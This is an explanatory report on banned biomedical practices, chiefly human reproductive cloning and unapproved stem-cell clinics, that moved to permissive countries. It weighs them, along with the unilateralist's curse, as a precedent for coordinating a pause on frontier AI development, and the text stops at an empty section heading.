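# Banned research and medical procedures that moved to permissive countries, as a precedent for frontier AI

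## Why one permissive country might undo everyone else's ban

Each country regulates research and medicine separately, so work that is a crime in one may be legal in another. In the spring of 2001, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, where the company Clonaid hoped to clone a human being. That June, its chief scientist, Brigitte Boisselier, told CNN that Clonaid was setting up a laboratory in another country, which she did not name, where the final step was legal (*Raelian Researchers Hope to Clone Humans*, 2001).

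If any country allows an activity, bans everywhere else may only move it there, where it is still dangerous and the rules may be looser. Lawrence (2019), in *Genetic engineering and human-animal hybrids*, saw biomedicine drifting towards a "two-tier system" in which some countries regulate very little and others refuse all but the earliest work. Lawrence expected loose rules to attract clinics that charge high prices for useless or harmful treatments, and thought that agreed international standards might be unachievable.

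The worry that one permissive country might undo everyone else's ban has come up over at least six practices. Reproductive cloning makes a baby with the nuclear DNA of an existing person. Some clinics sell stem-cell treatments without the trials and licence a medicines regulator requires. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors move the nuclear DNA of an egg or early embryo into a donor egg or embryo, so that the child has the donor's mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to descendants. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property and could make a pathogen more dangerous. In commercial surrogacy, a woman carries a child for other people for pay.

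### Who moves, and where

The *home country* is the one whose ban or limit people want to avoid. The *host country* is where they, or others, then do the restricted work. In *Circumvention Tourism*, the legal scholar Cohen (2012) gives the example of two men who cannot lawfully pay a surrogate in Canada and turn to a clinic in Anand, India, where payment was legal at the time. Canada is the home country and India is the host, which Cohen calls the "destination country".

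*Relocation* means that the same people or firms move restricted work to another country. Celltex Therapeutics, a company in Houston, took stem cells from patients, grew them in a laboratory and injected them back. After the FDA warned that this needed its approval, Celltex told customers they would go to Mexico for the procedure, as Cossins reported in *Stem-Cell Clinic Moves to Mexico*. Celltex had to move very little of its operation. The cells stayed in storage in Houston, and Scientific American reported that the company was building a new laboratory there.

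*Substitution* means that different people abroad do the work that the home country has restricted. In 2001 the US government limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. *Progress in human embryonic stem cell research in the United States* (Vakili and colleagues, 2015) found that this policy encouraged independent research in countries without such limits. It also found no significant overall effect on US research, which lagged briefly and then kept pace with related fields while a few states provided their own funding.

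*Displacement* occurs when one host country closes to a trade and the trade moves to another. Commercial surrogacy for foreign couples moved from India to Thailand, and then to Nepal and Cambodia.

An *extraterritorial law*, which punishes a country's own citizens or firms for what they do abroad, can in principle stop relocation, and it can stop patients from travelling. In *Circumvention Tourism*, Cohen concludes that customary international law allows countries to extend their criminal bans in this way, at least for the medical services the paper covers, but does not require them to. Such a law cannot stop substitution, because the people doing the work are citizens of other countries.

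### What counts as a ban

A ban can be a criminal law, a licensing rule, a funding limit or a professional norm. All four applied to human cloning in the United States in 2001, and each bound different people.

A criminal ban applies to everyone in its territory, whoever funds the work, but in mid-2001 few US states had banned human cloning. *Raelian biochemist insists she will clone human*, a news story from that summer reproduced by the Cult Education Institute, listed only California, Michigan, Louisiana and Rhode Island. The New Atlantis' *Appendix* on state cloning laws has a longer list, with seven states that forbid cloning for any purpose and ten that forbid only cloning to produce children, but it lists no federal law beyond limits on funding. In most of the country, a would-be cloner did not need to go abroad to avoid breaking criminal law.

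Under a licensing rule, it is illegal to carry out the procedure on people until the regulator approves it. In March 2001 the FDA wrote to researchers asserting this kind of authority over clinical research that used cloning to create a human being, according to the FDA's *Therapeutic Cloning and Genome Modification*. Boisselier disputed that authority but told CNN that she would rather spend her time and money on the science than on a court case.

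A funding limit binds only those who take the money. A presidential memorandum had barred federal funds for cloning a human being, which mattered to laboratories that depended on federal grants but not to Clonaid, which had a private backer. A professional norm has even less legal force. It can still be strong in practice because most scientists need colleagues, journals and jobs, but someone who has already given up on a scientific career can ignore it. Many scientists outside the United States were keeping to a voluntary moratorium on human cloning at the time, according to the story the Cult Education Institute reposted.

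Host countries seldom pass statutes permitting what other countries ban. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) covers policies from 106 countries, including guidelines and professional codes as well as laws. Seventy countries prohibited heritable editing and five more prohibited it with possible exceptions, according to Dalhousie University (2020). None explicitly permitted it. The other 31 had no clear stance or no policy, and a scientist looking for somewhere to work might treat the lack of a clear ban as permission. Cohen points to a further gap in the trade in human organs, where patients travel to countries that ban the sale but enforce the law laxly.

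### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a general reason why at least one country is likely to be permissive. Suppose that several actors can each take a step that affects everybody. Each cares only about the common good and decides on its own independent estimate of whether the step would do more good than harm. These estimates contain errors. If the step is actually harmful, most of the actors will probably see that, but it takes only one who overrates it badly enough to go ahead, so the most optimistic actor determines the outcome for everyone.

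In one of their imagined cases, twenty technologically advanced nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it. One judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost a degree. None of the nations is selfish or systematically biased. The particles are released because the outcome depends on the highest estimate of the benefits rather than the average one, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overvalued the prize.

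In the model, each actor's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error, and the errors are independent of one another. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, so the step is plainly a bad idea. A single actor has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good one. With four actors, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 50%.

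If scientists defer to their own country's law, the problem only moves from scientists to countries. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, the country with the most favorable view of the activity is the most likely to allow it.

The arithmetic for countries is short. Let *p* be the chance that any one country permits the work, and *n* the number of countries where somebody could do it. One country refuses with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, all of them refuse with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance *P* that at least one permits the work is what remains:

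*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* = 0.02, each country is 98% likely to say no. With 190 countries, roughly the number in the world, *P* is about 98%, and on average nearly four will say yes. If only 5 countries could do the work, *P* falls to about 10%. *P* reaches 50% at 35 countries.

To match the effect of scarcity through persuasion alone, campaigners would have to cut each country's chance of permitting the work from one in 50 to about one in 1,800. That would bring the chance that at least one of 190 countries permits it down to 10%. The result also depends heavily on what counts as permission. If a country permits whatever it does not forbid, the survey of heritable editing suggests a *p* nearer 0.29 (31 of 106 countries), and the chance that at least one country is open is about 82% even with only 5 countries.

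By the same calculation, a treaty that every country must ratify would fail about 98% of the time if each of 190 governments had a 2% chance of refusing. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because when any actor can block a plan, the most pessimistic one decides the outcome.

This calculation rests on strong assumptions, including that countries decide independently, when they plainly read each other's laws. If all 190 copied one leader, they would act as a single country and *P* would be 2%. But a government might also permit something because others have banned it, to win the business, and that would raise *P*.

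The formula also treats all countries as equally able to host the work. Many countries have clinics good enough for a fertility procedure, but most of the 190 could not host work that needs rare equipment or a large number of specialists, even if their laws allowed it.

The calculation also assumes that permission leads to action, but somebody still has to want to do the work, pay for it and succeed. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone does the work in a country that permits it, the chance that it happens in at least one of 190 countries drops from 98% to about 32%. This is perhaps the easiest of the three assumptions to overlook, because the laws are public and easier to count than the people waiting to use them.

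*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in any group of actors, since rational ones can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues had themselves worked out such a correction. An actor who finds the step attractive should take into account that everyone else has probably judged it worse, and require a higher estimate of its value before acting. In their example, the required estimate rises to 0.54 for two actors and to 1 for four. They doubted that real people could do the calculation, and proposed simpler norms, such as deferring to a majority vote or agreeing to wait. American microbiologists agreed to wait in 1974, suspending research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) until scientists agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

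*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without general consent has more often helped than hurt. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may look that way, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. The objection has some force for bans on research. If a ban is a mistake, a country that permits the research benefits everyone, and the formula gives only the chance that one country will break with the ban, not whether that country is wrong to do so.

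### Why people concerned with AI ask about these cases

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and people who want to slow its development have used biomedicine as a precedent. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. It listed human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples of technologies on which society had already "hit pause". The usual reply is that each state would have an incentive to defect from a moratorium even if all of them would be better off keeping it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) disputes this reply, which depends on self-interest, but the unilateralist's curse can arise without it. Companies might also relocate, and Redwood Research's *Frontier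 AI companies probably can't leave the US* notes that AI firms have already tried to use the threat of relocation to prevent regulation. The matter became more pressing in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by the Institute for Progress's count, asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

The definition of frontier AI above is close to the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but the term has no settled meaning. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists rival definitions based on relative capability, dangerous capability or the amount of computation, and adds that some people regard the whole idea as hype. A *training run* is the large computation that produces an AI model. Regulators often measure it by the number of arithmetic operations, and *Domestic frontier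 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives 10^26 operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny, a scale that only a few companies could reach, once or twice a year. *Compute* is the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run models; the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also includes the software that manages them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that only rich states that control laboratories, data centres and chip factories would have the resources to build AI far beyond human ability, so an *n* of 5 may be more accurate than 190 for such a project. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and they can be sent across a border as easily as any other file, unlike the chips used to produce them.

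## Reproductive cloning was announced abroad and never shown to have happened

Between 1998 and 2004, three men and a company announced that they would clone a human being or already had. None of them produced evidence. The company, Clonaid, reportedly moved abroad to do it. Nobody at the time knew how to keep a cloned human embryo alive past its first few divisions. Scientists worked that out in 2013, and by then the announcements had mostly stopped.

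### How cloning works and why it mostly fails

Reproductive cloning uses a technique called somatic cell nuclear transfer, which produced Dolly the sheep, whose birth in Scotland became public in February 1997. A technician removes the nucleus, which holds nearly all of the DNA, from an unfertilised egg. The technician then places a body cell from the animal to be copied against the emptied egg and applies electric pulses. According to an Oxford University Press textbook, the pulses fuse the two cells and start the egg developing, as a sperm normally would. If the embryo keeps growing, it is placed in the womb of a surrogate mother.

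Most cloned embryos die. The textbook says Dolly started from 434 sheep eggs, and Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing* reports 277 nuclear transfers for that one lamb. One reason is that the egg has only days to reset the chemical marks that keep some of the body cell's genes on and others off, and it often resets them incompletely. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, compared cloned monkey embryos with embryos made by injecting sperm into eggs. The clones had lost some of the marks that distinguish a mother's copy of a gene from a father's, and their placentas were overgrown and calcified. Losses of cloned rhesus fetuses peaked around day 40 of pregnancy, about a hundred days earlier than in the comparison group.

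Monkeys are the best available guide to what would happen in people. In January 2018, a laboratory in Shanghai announced the first two monkeys cloned by Dolly's method (Chinese Academy of Sciences, *Meet Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua*, 2018). Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018) gives the numbers for those two, which were cloned from fetal cells, and Smithsonian Magazine gives the numbers for a parallel attempt with adult cells. The same institute later cloned a gene-edited monkey (Liu, Cai and colleagues, *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, 2019) and then moved on to rhesus monkeys.

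| Attempt (year reported) | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaques, fetal cells (2018) | 79 | 21 | 2, both healthy | Axios |
| Long-tailed macaques, adult cells (2018) | 181 | 42 | 2, both died within hours | Smithsonian Magazine |
| Gene-edited long-tailed macaque (2019) | 325 | 65 | 5 | Liu and colleagues |
| Rhesus monkeys, standard method (2024) | 484 | 96 | 1, died within a day | Liao and colleagues |
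| Rhesus monkeys, modified method (2024) | 11 | 7 | 1, healthy after two years | Liao and colleagues |

The two healthy monkeys announced in 2018 took 127 eggs, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, and six pregnancies. In the modified method, the team moved the inner cells of a cloned embryo into the outer shell of an ordinary one to give the fetus a normal placenta. The apparent large improvement is based on one monkey, and the team had to make 113 cloned embryos to get 11 worth transferring.

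Even cloned animals that are born alive may not be healthy. *Factors influencing the efficiency of generating genetically engineered pigs by nuclear transfer* reports 318 cloned piglets, of which 75 were stillborn and another 100 died soon after birth.

### The people who said they would do it

Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, announced in January 1998 that he planned to open fertility clinics to clone people. In early 2001 the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported that there was no proof of any such clinic in the United States. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely concluded in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) that Seed seemed to have done nothing.

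Two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, promised the first human clone within two years. Both later said they had started cloned pregnancies. Greely's account gives no location for these pregnancies, and neither man announced a birth. In October 2003, on the eve of a fertility conference in Texas, Zavos told reporters that he had frozen a cloned human embryo of ten cells and was preparing to implant it in a woman. *The move to preserve therapeutic cloning* (Birmingham, 2003) reports that he offered no data. Robert Lanza, whose company had cloned around 100 cows, thought it unlikely that anyone would freeze an embryo at that stage unless it had already stopped dividing. He also suspected that the ten "cells" were fragments of a broken embryo. At the conference, Zavos presented work on cow embryos.

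Clonaid went furthest. The Raelians, a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, founded it about three months after the news of Dolly. The Center for Public Integrity reported that by early 2001 fifty women had volunteered to carry cloned embryos, and a wealthy couple who wanted a copy of their dead daughter had promised money. According to Greely, Clonaid moved to the Bahamas after the FDA stopped its work in West Virginia. On December 27, 2002, it announced that the first cloned baby, Eve, had been born the day before, and by 2004 it was claiming 14 cloned babies.

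A laboratory could have settled the matter by comparing Eve's DNA with that of the person she was supposedly cloned from, but Clonaid refused independent testing, citing the families' privacy. A Florida lawyer, Bernie Segal, sued the Raelians to make them present the baby, and they never offered any proof. Clonaid had paying clients, volunteers and a host country, but it almost certainly had no working technique for cloning a person, because nobody had one in 2002.

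The South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang appeared to have cloned human embryos. In March 2004 he reported in the journal *Science* that his team had done so and had grown stem cells from them, and a year later he reported 11 more stem-cell lines from 185 eggs. This was research cloning, in which scientists take cells from the embryo and never place it in a womb.

In October 2005 a critical opinion piece in The Weekly Standard described Hwang's plans for a World Stem Cell Foundation. Korean technicians would travel to places friendly to research cloning, such as Britain and California, and clone embryos there to order. The foundation would sell the resulting cells to scientists in countries such as France and Canada, which banned cloning but did not explicitly ban research on cells from cloned embryos. The American biologist Gerald Schatten, who supported the plan, said that scientists needed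 "some kind of a safe haven".

The plan cleverly exploited the difference between banning a procedure and banning its products, and it might well have been legal. But by December 2005 investigators had shown that Hwang's results were fraudulent, so the foundation had no technique to export.

### National bans and the failed treaty

In the United States, Republicans and Democrats both wanted to outlaw the cloning of babies but could not agree on how. Republican bills generally banned the creation of any cloned human embryo. Democratic bills generally banned only placing a cloned embryo in a womb, so that research could continue. Opponents of abortion objected that this would require scientists to destroy every embryo they made.

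A Republican bill to ban human cloning failed in the Senate in February 1998, with 42 of the 60 votes it needed to proceed, after the biotechnology industry lobbied heavily against it. In July 2001 the House of Representatives passed a total ban by 265 votes to 162, but the Senate never voted on it. The House rejected a narrower ban in 2007 by 213 votes to 204. *Cloning Policy in the United States*, from The New Atlantis, reports that none of these bills had become law. The remaining federal restraints were limits on funding and the FDA, which said it would refuse any request to clone a human being.

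Other countries moved faster, and by 2005 more than thirty had banned every form of human cloning. Canada's 2004 law, for example, made it a crime to create a human clone "by using any technique". Britain explicitly permitted research cloning, under regulation, in 2001. Greely found that many countries had never banned even reproductive cloning.

The same disagreement blocked a treaty at the United Nations. About 40 countries, led by Costa Rica and backed by the United States, demanded a ban on all human cloning. A group of 14, including Britain and China, wanted the treaty to ban only reproductive cloning and leave research cloning to each country. On November 6, 2003, delegates voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter for two years. In *International Policy Failures*, Tauer (2004) argued that reproductive and research cloning should be treated separately, because a ban on reproductive cloning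 was worth having on its own.

Governments gave up on a binding treaty. Schlatter reported in *Asian relief over UN compromise* that Italy proposed a non-binding declaration instead, and the General Assembly adopted one in 2005 with 84 countries in favour. The declaration called on members to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". Britain, India and South Korea voted against it.

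Negotiators broadly agreed to ban the cloning of babies, but the treaty failed because they tied that ban to a question on which they disagreed. The countries that blocked the treaty were not trying to protect anyone who wanted to clone babies. International law seems to deserve little credit for the absence of clones.

### Greely's puzzle

In 2013 a team in Oregon led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov cloned human embryos and grew stem cells from them, after years of work that used more than 15,000 monkey eggs. Other laboratories soon repeated the work, and by 2014 Mitalipov could do it with cells from adults. His team were the first people who could realistically have tried for a cloned baby. Oregon had no law restricting cloning, according to The New Atlantis, and there was no federal ban, so the FDA was the only regulatory obstacle. The team never put a cloned human embryo into a womb, and as far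 as Greely could tell in 2020, nobody else had either.

Greely called the lack of any confirmed human clone "a real mystery". The laws had hardly changed in twenty years, many countries still had no law against reproductive cloning, and the science had gone from impossible to difficult. He was most surprised that nobody had even announced a plan.

The closest thing to a plan since then concerns R3 Bio, a startup in Richmond, California. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that its founder, John Schloendorn, had pitched "brainless clones" as backup human bodies rather than as children, according to an extract republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Silicon Canals reported that the company categorically denies this. R3 Bio later stated that it works with microscopic structures in cell culture and not with live primates, but Improbable Research pointed out in *How to Not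 Say No, Corporately* (2026) that this statement did not address whether the coverage was accurate.

Animal cloning continues, most recently with yaks in Tibet (Yeung, *What's horned, fluffy, and ethically dubious?*, 2026). New legislation has covered other subjects, such as gene-edited babies in the law Japan passed in July 2026 (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026).

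Technical risk almost completely explains why there was no confirmed human clone before 2013. Darnovsky (2018), in *First monkeys, and then us?*, thought the controversy had faded partly because scientists could not clone primates. This limits human cloning as a precedent for pausing AI, since for most of this period there was no working technology to pause.

The explanation is weaker after 2013. Mark Westhusin, who helped to clone the first cat, told Birmingham that the real obstacle was logistics, because nobody could find 100 good eggs on a given day or enough surrogates. That would stop most clinics, but probably not a billionaire. The monkeys announced in 2018 took 127 eggs, which ten or eleven women could supply if each gave about a dozen per cycle. American egg donors typically receive about $5,000, so the eggs would cost little more than $50,000. The miscarriages, stillbirths and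 sick babies are a better reason to hold back, at least for people who care about the harm or could lose a medical licence. But neither obstacle explains why people have also stopped falsely claiming to have cloned someone, since a false claim requires no eggs or pregnancies.

Weak demand may account for some of that silence. Greely later told Live Science, in *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*, that there was "no good reason" to clone people. Identical twins are clones of each other yet are different people, so a bereaved couple would get a different child who looked like the one they had lost. Greely had doubted in 2020 that the public understood this, and some evidence supports that doubt. Clonaid found a couple willing to pay, and companies make a living from cloning dogs and polo ponies. Still, the few grieving or vain customers are a much smaller market than the infertile couples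 who look for surrogates abroad. A clinic could not easily stay in business serving them, especially if most of its pregnancies failed.

**Induced pluripotent stem cells** took away the main scientific reason to clone human embryos. Shinya Yamanaka made the first ones in 2006 by reprogramming ordinary mouse cells into an embryo-like state, and human versions followed in 2007. They match the patient, as cells from a cloned embryo would, but making them doesn't require collecting eggs or destroying embryos. They are no use to someone who wants a baby, so they affected reproductive cloning indirectly, by leaving fewer laboratories with a reason to learn the technique. Joe Massey, a fertility doctor in Atlanta, had warned in 2003 that if 100 scientists learned to clone human cells, only one would need to go on to reproduction. The unilateralist's curse applies here to scientists as it does to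 countries, and the new cells probably kept down the number of scientists who learned the technique.

They may also have diverted some vain billionaires from reproductive cloning. In July 2026 the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson said that he had cloned himself "as a newborn". He had only had some of his cells reprogrammed in this way, as Landymore (2026) pointed out in *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*.

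Fear of disgrace weighed most on the people with the skill to clone, because someone with that much training usually has a career to lose. Liu Zhen, who carried out the nuclear transfers for the cloned monkeys announced in 2018, had practised and refined the procedure for three years, and a senior colleague said that not everybody could do it quickly and precisely enough.

Cloning researchers also had a shared reason to shun anyone who tried to clone a baby. Several told Birmingham that claims like Zavos's were helping the campaign to ban their own work, and in September 2003 more than 60 science academies asked the UN to prohibit reproductive cloning while leaving research cloning legal. The shunning was far from total, since the organisers of the Texas conference let Zavos speak. But the few people able to do the work cared a good deal about what other scientists thought of them, unlike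 the Raelians, who could not do it. Concern for reputation also fits the dates better than fear of prison. Greely suggests that the prison sentence China gave He Jiankui for making gene-edited babies may have frightened others, but it came at the end of 2019, more than six years after the first cloned human embryos.

**A few undetected attempts** that failed are quite plausible, but a living clone is much less so. Most cloned monkey fetuses die early, and the miscarriage of a cloned human embryo would look like any other. Even a healthy cloned child would be hard to identify without a DNA test, which the parents might have good reason to avoid. But a programme with a fair chance of success would be harder to hide. If it matched the rate for the gene-edited monkeys, it would need about 13 surrogates for each birth, as well as egg donors and laboratory staff, who would all have to keep quiet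 for years.

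## How unapproved stem-cell clinics move between countries

Stem-cell clinics have a large market and a procedure that an ordinary doctor can carry out, whether or not it helps anyone, while the people who wanted to clone babies had few customers and no working technique. When the Netherlands, Germany and Costa Rica each barred the business, the operators continued, or tried to continue, in another country.

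Doctors have long used blood-forming stem cells to treat leukaemia and some other diseases of the blood and immune system. The clinics sell stem cells for nearly every other condition. *The unregulated commercialization of stem cell treatments* (Sipp, 2011) cites one website that listed more than 180 conditions as treatable. At the time, no large controlled trial had shown that stem cells worked better than standard care for diabetes, stroke, spinal cord injury or multiple sclerosis.

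### How the business works

Most clinics start with the patient's own blood, bone marrow or fat, while others use cells from donated umbilical cords. Scientific American described the procedure for fat, in which the doctor performs liposuction, separates out the cells with chemicals, spins them in a centrifuge and injects them where the patient hurts. The researcher Laertis Ikonomou wrote in Bostonia, Boston University's magazine, that clinics typically do all this in one day. Patients cannot check what is in the syringe, and according to Ikonomou, clinics often advertise the crude mixture they get from fat as stem cells.

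Clinics find their patients online. Their websites list patents, scientific advisers and registered trials, but they offer videos of grateful patients instead of trial results. Some clinics work with travel companies. In June 2026 the American firm PlacidWay announced that it would help foreign patients reach a stem-cell clinic in Mexico City (PR Urgent, *PlacidWay Partners With MexStemCells Clinic to Expand Medical Tourism Access*, 2026).

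Patients generally pay out of pocket, and few clinics publish their prices. *The American stem cell sell in 2021* (Turner, 2021) found prices for only 56 of 1,480 American businesses, with a median of $4,000. Clinics in Panama charge between $5,000 and $50,000.

The clinics also need a country that regulates the injection as a medical procedure rather than as a medicine. A licensed doctor can often start offering a new procedure immediately, while a company must first test a new medicine in trials that can take many years. Sipp found that Germany and Japan gave doctors so much freedom to use untested treatments that clinics could operate there almost unhindered. In China and Thailand, clinics relied on weak enforcement of the rules.

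An unapproved stem-cell clinic is easy to move because it needs only a few doctors, some laboratory equipment and rented rooms. It has no product licence to lose by leaving. Most of its patients fly in anyway, so it can change countries and keep its website, reputation and most of its market.

### The XCell-Center

Cornelis Kleinbloesem, a Dutch entrepreneur, ran a stem-cell treatment business in the Netherlands until January 2007, when the Dutch government barred private institutions from providing stem-cell therapy. He opened the XCell-Center in Germany that year, first in Cologne and later also in Düsseldorf.

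Britain and the Netherlands allowed such injections only in clinical trials, but Germany let licensed clinics sell them, the BMJ reported in *Stem cell treatment in Germany is under scrutiny after child's death* (2010). A European Union regulation would require companies to prove that their cell treatments were safe and effective, but it gave existing businesses time to comply, and the XCell-Center sold the injections during that time. The BMJ gave the deadline as 2012, while UPI's *Germany shuts down stem cell clinic* (2011) reported that the grace period ended in January 2011.

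*Stem cell tourism*, by MacGregor, Petersen and Munsie, describes how the clinic rented floors in Catholic hospitals, which made its treatments look ethically safe, and used Germany's reputation for good medicine to attract patients. One Australian patient told the researchers that going to Germany was reassuring compared with going to a poor country. The paper gives prices from €3,000 to more than €10,000, and UPI reported charges of up to $37,000. By late 2010 the clinic claimed more than 3,500 patients. If they paid an average of €5,000, it took in €17.5 million in under four years.

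In spring 2010 a ten-year-old boy from Azerbaijan nearly died of bleeding after a surgeon at the XCell clinic injected cells into his brain. That August an 18-month-old child died hours after a similar injection. Kutter (2010) reported in *Death forces authorities to place restrictions on the Düsseldorf company XCell* that the magazine WirtschaftsWoche knew of three other near-catastrophes. The clinic dismissed the surgeon and blamed the operations, not the cells. It may well have been right about the immediate cause, since any needle in the brain can cause bleeding, but it had no good evidence that the cells were worth that risk. Most of its data came from questionnaires that patients answered by email or telephone.

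Before the child's death, German authorities had seen no way to intervene. Afterwards, the national regulator of cell treatments judged that the harm from the brain injections far exceeded what was medically acceptable. In late October 2010, opposition politicians asked in parliament why the government had been so slow. The federal health ministry quoted the regulator's report but replied that the state of North Rhine-Westphalia and the regional medical association were responsible for acting on it. The state eventually stopped the clinic from supplying its cells. The clinic closed in the spring of 2011 and later filed for insolvency.

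Kleinbloesem's next company was Cells4Health. MacGregor and colleagues report that it opened a clinic in Beirut, which sent patients' bone marrow cells to a British laboratory for processing. Labiotech's *Stem Cell Tourism makes Big Promises but may End your Life…* also reports a clinic in India. But in The National's *Dubai stem cell marketer linked to baby death*, the Beirut surgeon named on the company's website said he had only discussed the idea over dinner, and the head of the British laboratory denied any connection. Kleinbloesem said Cells4Health had no clinic yet, referred patients to other people's clinics and had applied to two countries for permission to open its own. Dubai's health authority ordered the company's local agent to stop work.

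Kleinbloesem clearly took the sales operation abroad again, but it is less clear how many patients he treated there. The Dutch closure had not made doctors and laboratories wary of working with him, but a child's death and a public ban seem to have done so.

### The Institute for Cellular Medicine

Neil Riordan, an entrepreneur from Arizona, opened a clinic in Costa Rica in the mid-2000s. It operated as both the Institute for Cellular Medicine and the Stem Cell Institute. In 2006 the health ministry gave it permits to collect and store stem cells from umbilical cords. When the clinic began injecting cells into patients, Costa Rica's National Academy of Medicine complained to the ministry in 2007, according to The Tico Times' *Stem Cell Treatment Clinic Closes* (2010). The ministry did not order the treatments to stop until May 2010.

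By then the clinic had treated more than 400 people, according to the Institute for Cellular Medicine (2010), or as many as 700, according to The World (2016). Most were foreigners. The Tico Times reported that patients spent an average of $12,000, while The World reported that the clinic treated Costa Ricans for free.

On June 4, 2010, the company announced that the ministry had made it unwelcome and left it no choice but to close. Three days later, the Stem Cell Institute issued a statement calling the closure voluntary. The health minister also insisted that the institute had made its own decision and that she had only enforced the ban on treating people with adult stem cells. The clinic made its living from those treatments, so enforcing the ban had nearly the same effect as ordering it to close.

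Riordan had little to move because he had already opened a clinic in Panama City in 2007, and it had treated more than 150 people. The company said that with a partner hospital it could now treat over 200 patients a month. At that rate, it would take about two months to treat as many patients as it had counted in Costa Rica in five years. The company invited its Costa Rican patients to come to Panama for further care.

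Riordan praised Panama's "clear laws". But Panama's health ministry, apparently unaware that the country had become a host for stem-cell treatment, told The World that it did not permit such treatment at all and that no clinic in the country offered it.

Both founders had another country available before they lost the first, or soon after. Sipp thought in 2011 that closing a clinic often just moved it elsewhere, although Britain and the Netherlands seemed to have got rid of the problem at home.

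### How many clinics there are

Researchers count clinics by searching the web for businesses that advertise stem cells and reading what they offer. They miss clinics that advertise in languages or places they did not search. They also cannot tell from a website whether a clinic has thousands of patients or none.

The early figures are rough. By 2011 Sipp had found more than 300 companies advertising mainly in English, and he cited estimates of 100 to 150 in China and hundreds in Russia. The University of Sydney's *Dubious marketing of stem cell therapies revealed* (2016) summarises a 2016 count by a team led by John Rasko, the largest worldwide count up to then. Rasko said that clinics had started mostly in developing countries with weak laws or lax enforcement and had more recently spread to rich ones. The United States had the most, with 187, followed by India with 35.

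That same summer, Leigh Turner and Paul Knoepfler counted 570 clinics in the United States alone, three times as many as Rasko's team did. *Important Rasko team paper on global distribution of stem cell clinics* (2016), a post on Knoepfler's blog The Niche, notes that the two teams searched differently. The gap shows roughly how much these counts depend on the search method.

More recent counts cover one country or one product. Many clinics now also sell *exosomes*, tiny packets that cells release. *Uncovering the gray zone* counted businesses offering exosomes and other substances that stem cells secrete. In *Unproven stem cell-based interventions marketed as treatments in Panama*, Solis, Quintana and colleagues (2026) searched for every business selling such interventions in that country.

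| Date | What the researchers counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Stem-cell websites worldwide | 417 websites; most clinics in the US (187), India (35), Mexico (28), China (23) and Australia (19) | University of Sydney |
| February 2016 | US sellers | 351 businesses, 570 clinics | Turner |
| March 2021 | US sellers | 1,480 businesses, 2,754 clinics | Turner |
| July–November 2022 | Sellers of exosomes and similar products worldwide | 114 businesses, led by the US (34), Mexico (10), the United Arab Emirates (8) and Malaysia (7) | *Uncovering the gray zone* |
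| October 2025 | Sellers in Panama | 6 businesses, 5 more than in earlier studies | Solis and colleagues |

The count of American stem-cell clinics nearly quintupled in five years, but some of the increase came from better searching. *Characterizing Direct-to-Consumer Stem Cell Businesses in the Southwest United States* raised an earlier count for six states from 128 businesses to 169, partly by adding state and city names to the search terms. Turner used Google Maps and automatic alerts as well as ordinary searches. But many of the alerts were for companies announcing that they had just opened, so a good part of the growth was real.

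Counts per head can also mislead. Rasko's team ranked the Cayman Islands first in the world, with 364 clinics per ten million people, but the islands had about 55,000 inhabitants and so only two clinics.

The counts do show that crossing a border is only one way to get around the rules. *The malignant niche* reports that the first sellers, in the early 2000s, were American and European, and that a second wave, often based in developing economies, followed after authorities closed several of the early sellers and prosecuted their owners. By 2016 the business was flourishing in the United States again, mostly because US regulators seldom enforced their own rules. Rasko's count included 16 clinics in Britain, where Sipp had thought the problem was solved.

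### Where patients travel in 2026

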